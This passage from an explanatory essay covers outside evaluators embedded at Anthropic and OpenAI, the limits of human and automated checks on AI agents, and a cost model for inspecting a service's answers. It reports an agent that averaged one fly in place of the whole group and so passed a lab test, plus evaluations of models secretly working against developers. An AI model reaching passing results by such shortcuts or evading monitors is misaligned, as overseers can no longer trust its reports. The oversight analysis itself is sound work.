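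AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders examine their work more closely. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. At the end of the month, both companies and several others signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR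 may publicly question. Other assessors have less access and, at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, need permission to publish.

OpenAI's pilot is more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
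| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) finds the pilot much more restrictive than Altman promised.

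These assessors mainly look for severe risks. Their published reviews of Anthropic's August risk report cover misalignment and the automation of AI research. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, although it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company's own staff might find it difficult to disagree publicly in this way.

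Neither programme seems likely to find ordinary faults like the outdated export instructions. METR can't access customer data at Anthropic, so it can't check a random sample of real conversations as the hypothetical inspectors do. Transluce's work comes closest to checking hidden quality, because it looks for what OpenAI's evaluations miss, but it covers alignment rather than whether invoices export correctly. Test results also may not reflect everyday use well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it's very hard to make such results informative outside the settings researchers tested.

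Independence is also a problem because the companies choose their assessors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. A visit with an agreed scope and end date is like one of Varas's scheduled reviews, in which the visitor can learn a lot but the company has time to prepare. METR's arrangement at Anthropic could work more like random inspection if METR's staff are free to choose what to examine and when.

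### People and automated checks

Inspecting an AI agent's work can take much longer than reading a chatbot's answer. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, cites an experiment in which five cooperating AI agents answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Checking 500 such tasks a day would take about 30 full-time inspectors.

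Passi and Singh also observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the permitted range and passed the test. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

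Passi and Singh conclude that a person with an approval button is a sufficient safeguard only if they also understand the system, can see what it is doing, can control what it may do and have time to intervene. Otherwise the user takes the blame for failures that the developer and employer made hard to prevent. They recommend that organisations using agents obtain the right to inspect records after an incident, decide in advance who can stop an agent, and give reviewers enough time. They also want incident reports to cover results that an agent reached by an unacceptable method. Because their evidence comes largely from one laboratory, it is a better guide to how oversight can fail than to how often it does.

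Automated checking can shorten the delay because software can check every answer. Suppose a model checks all 100,000 of the service's daily answers, recognises only half of the bad ones and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the good ones. Its daily flags rise from 3,470 to 3,846 after the faulty update. By the simple formula, the company would detect the problem in about eight hours, even though most of the flags are wrong.

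That speed depends on the checker's error rate staying the same. If customers start asking harder questions and the rate of false flags goes from 3 to 3.4 per cent, the count rises by about as much as it does after the faulty update. If the checker can't recognise a particular fault, having it read every answer won't reveal that fault. The checker would also have accepted the fly result if it had compared only the final numbers. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they needed to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, as saying that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

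People could study a small sample closely enough to find unfamiliar faults, and software could then look for the same faults everywhere. For example, once someone had noticed the mistake with the fly, a few lines of code could check that every fly contributed to the average. Companies would still need people to examine work that the software had passed, to find the faults it missed.

### How much to inspect

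Inspection and complaints provide separate evidence, so the AI service can add them together. The table assumes that inspectors recognise every bad answer and flag no good ones.

| Answers inspected a day | Delay | Bad answers per fault | Conversations read a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 days | 35,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 24 days | 19,000 | 18,250 |
| 100 | 17 days | 13,000 | 36,500 |
| 500 | 4.8 days | 3,800 | 182,500 |
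| 2,000 | 1.3 days | 1,000 | 730,000 |

The first few inspections each day prevent the most bad answers. If three such faults occur each year, checking one answer a day prevents about 1,700 bad answers a year. Adding a five-hundredth inspection each day costs just as much as the first but prevents only about 20 more, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least about 18 times as much harm as an inspection costs. That could easily be true of medical advice but probably isn't for film recommendations.

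The company could instead accept more false alarms. Allowing one every 100 days rather than every 1,000 shortens every delay in the table by a third. Without inspections, this change prevents more than 10,000 bad answers for each additional false alarm, but with 500 inspections a day it prevents only about 1,200. A company that relies on complaints should therefore investigate weaker signals than one that inspects its work, although the engineers who investigate may object after several false alarms in a year.

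Inspection also intrudes on people who have no complaint. To check 500 answers a day, employees would read 182,500 conversations a year, some about illnesses, debts or divorces. The company could inspect only the conversations of users who agree, but those users may ask different questions from everyone else. Removing names protects people somewhat, though an inspector may need the personal details to judge whether the advice was right. An automated checker could reduce how many conversations employees read, but customers may not want a second system processing their conversations either.

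Relying on complaints is reasonable when users notice a failure quickly, know whom to tell and want it corrected, and when the company can still undo the harm. If a fault produced obvious gibberish and 30 per cent of affected users reported it, complaints would rise from 200 to 440 a day and trigger the alarm in under two hours, so daily inspections would add almost nothing. But with mistaken refunds, flattering advice or postponed eye appointments, a principal who waits for complaints may never learn of the failure, or may learn of it only after a patient has lost her sight.
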